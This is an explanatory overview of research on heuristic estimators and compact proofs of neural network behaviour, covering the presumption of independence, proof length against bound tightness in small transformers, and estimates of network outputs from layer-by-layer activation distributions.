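*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If two events have no known connection, the default estimate of the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. For example, a random number x up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the rule gives a probability of about 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime, making them twin primes like 11 and 13. Accounting for known connections between the two events raises this estimate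 by about 30%. The rule gives the same first estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

Such an estimate can therefore be wrong in two ways. The number of pairs in some range may be unusually high or low by chance, and the calculated probabilities allow for that. But they do not allow for someone noticing a connection that overturns the whole estimate. Adding up influence scores makes a similar default assumption, because it treats training examples as if they did not interact.

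Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, a program that always gives a best guess and revises it as people supply arguments, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. They list six properties a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and they knew of no estimator with all six. They also expect valid arguments to sometimes make a guess worse. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, because if it could predict that a guess was too low, it should already have raised the guess.

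In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues measured how quickly proofs become loose as they get shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, worked out how the networks did it, and used this to prove minimum levels of accuracy.

| Type of proof | Approximate number of operations | Average proven accuracy |
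|---|---|---|
| Check every possible input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyse the network's main parts separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how those parts work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| A similar short proof with cruder error limits | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The first figure is the true accuracy, so the other proofs understate it by increasing amounts. Each network contains small components that the explanation does not account for. Gross and colleagues could not tell how these components' effects combine, so they had to assume the worst combination in their proofs, and the resulting errors compounded.

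ARC heuristically estimated the accuracy of the same kind of network by approximating these errors instead of bounding them. The estimate was much closer to the true accuracy than the short proofs were. But a newly discovered pattern in the network could overturn it, and ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for patterns would make this rare.

ARC measures how much an explanation accounts for by adding two quantities in bits: the number of coincidences the explanation relies on, and how surprising the behaviour remains once one accepts the explanation. For example, suppose a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs TRUE in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. It falls to about 107 if one notices that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. It falls to 23, with nothing left unexplained, if one notices that one half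 of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. This explanation is also a proof, while the one about the OR gate is only a reason to expect TRUE more often.

Later work has extended both approaches. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to grade explanations, since more faithful explanations allow tighter bounds and shorter proofs. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such proofs from a crosscoder, which breaks down a network's activity in many layers into a shared set of features. Researchers could then avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model. However, the bounds are informative only within single layers and are still vacuous for a whole model.

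*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) obtained exact results by narrowing the claim. In a modified network of about GPT-2's size, a solver verified how a small circuit handles closing quotation marks, but only for a fixed set of 1,280 prompts.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output without running any inputs through it, by following the approximate distribution of activity from one layer to the next. For networks of fixed depth and width n, they prove that their best method can reach a given average error about n times as fast as random sampling, if the network is wide enough and the target error small enough. In experiments on networks 256 neurons wide, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient. This guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it averages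 over networks with random weights, so it does not limit the error for any particular network. It also does not cover networks after training.
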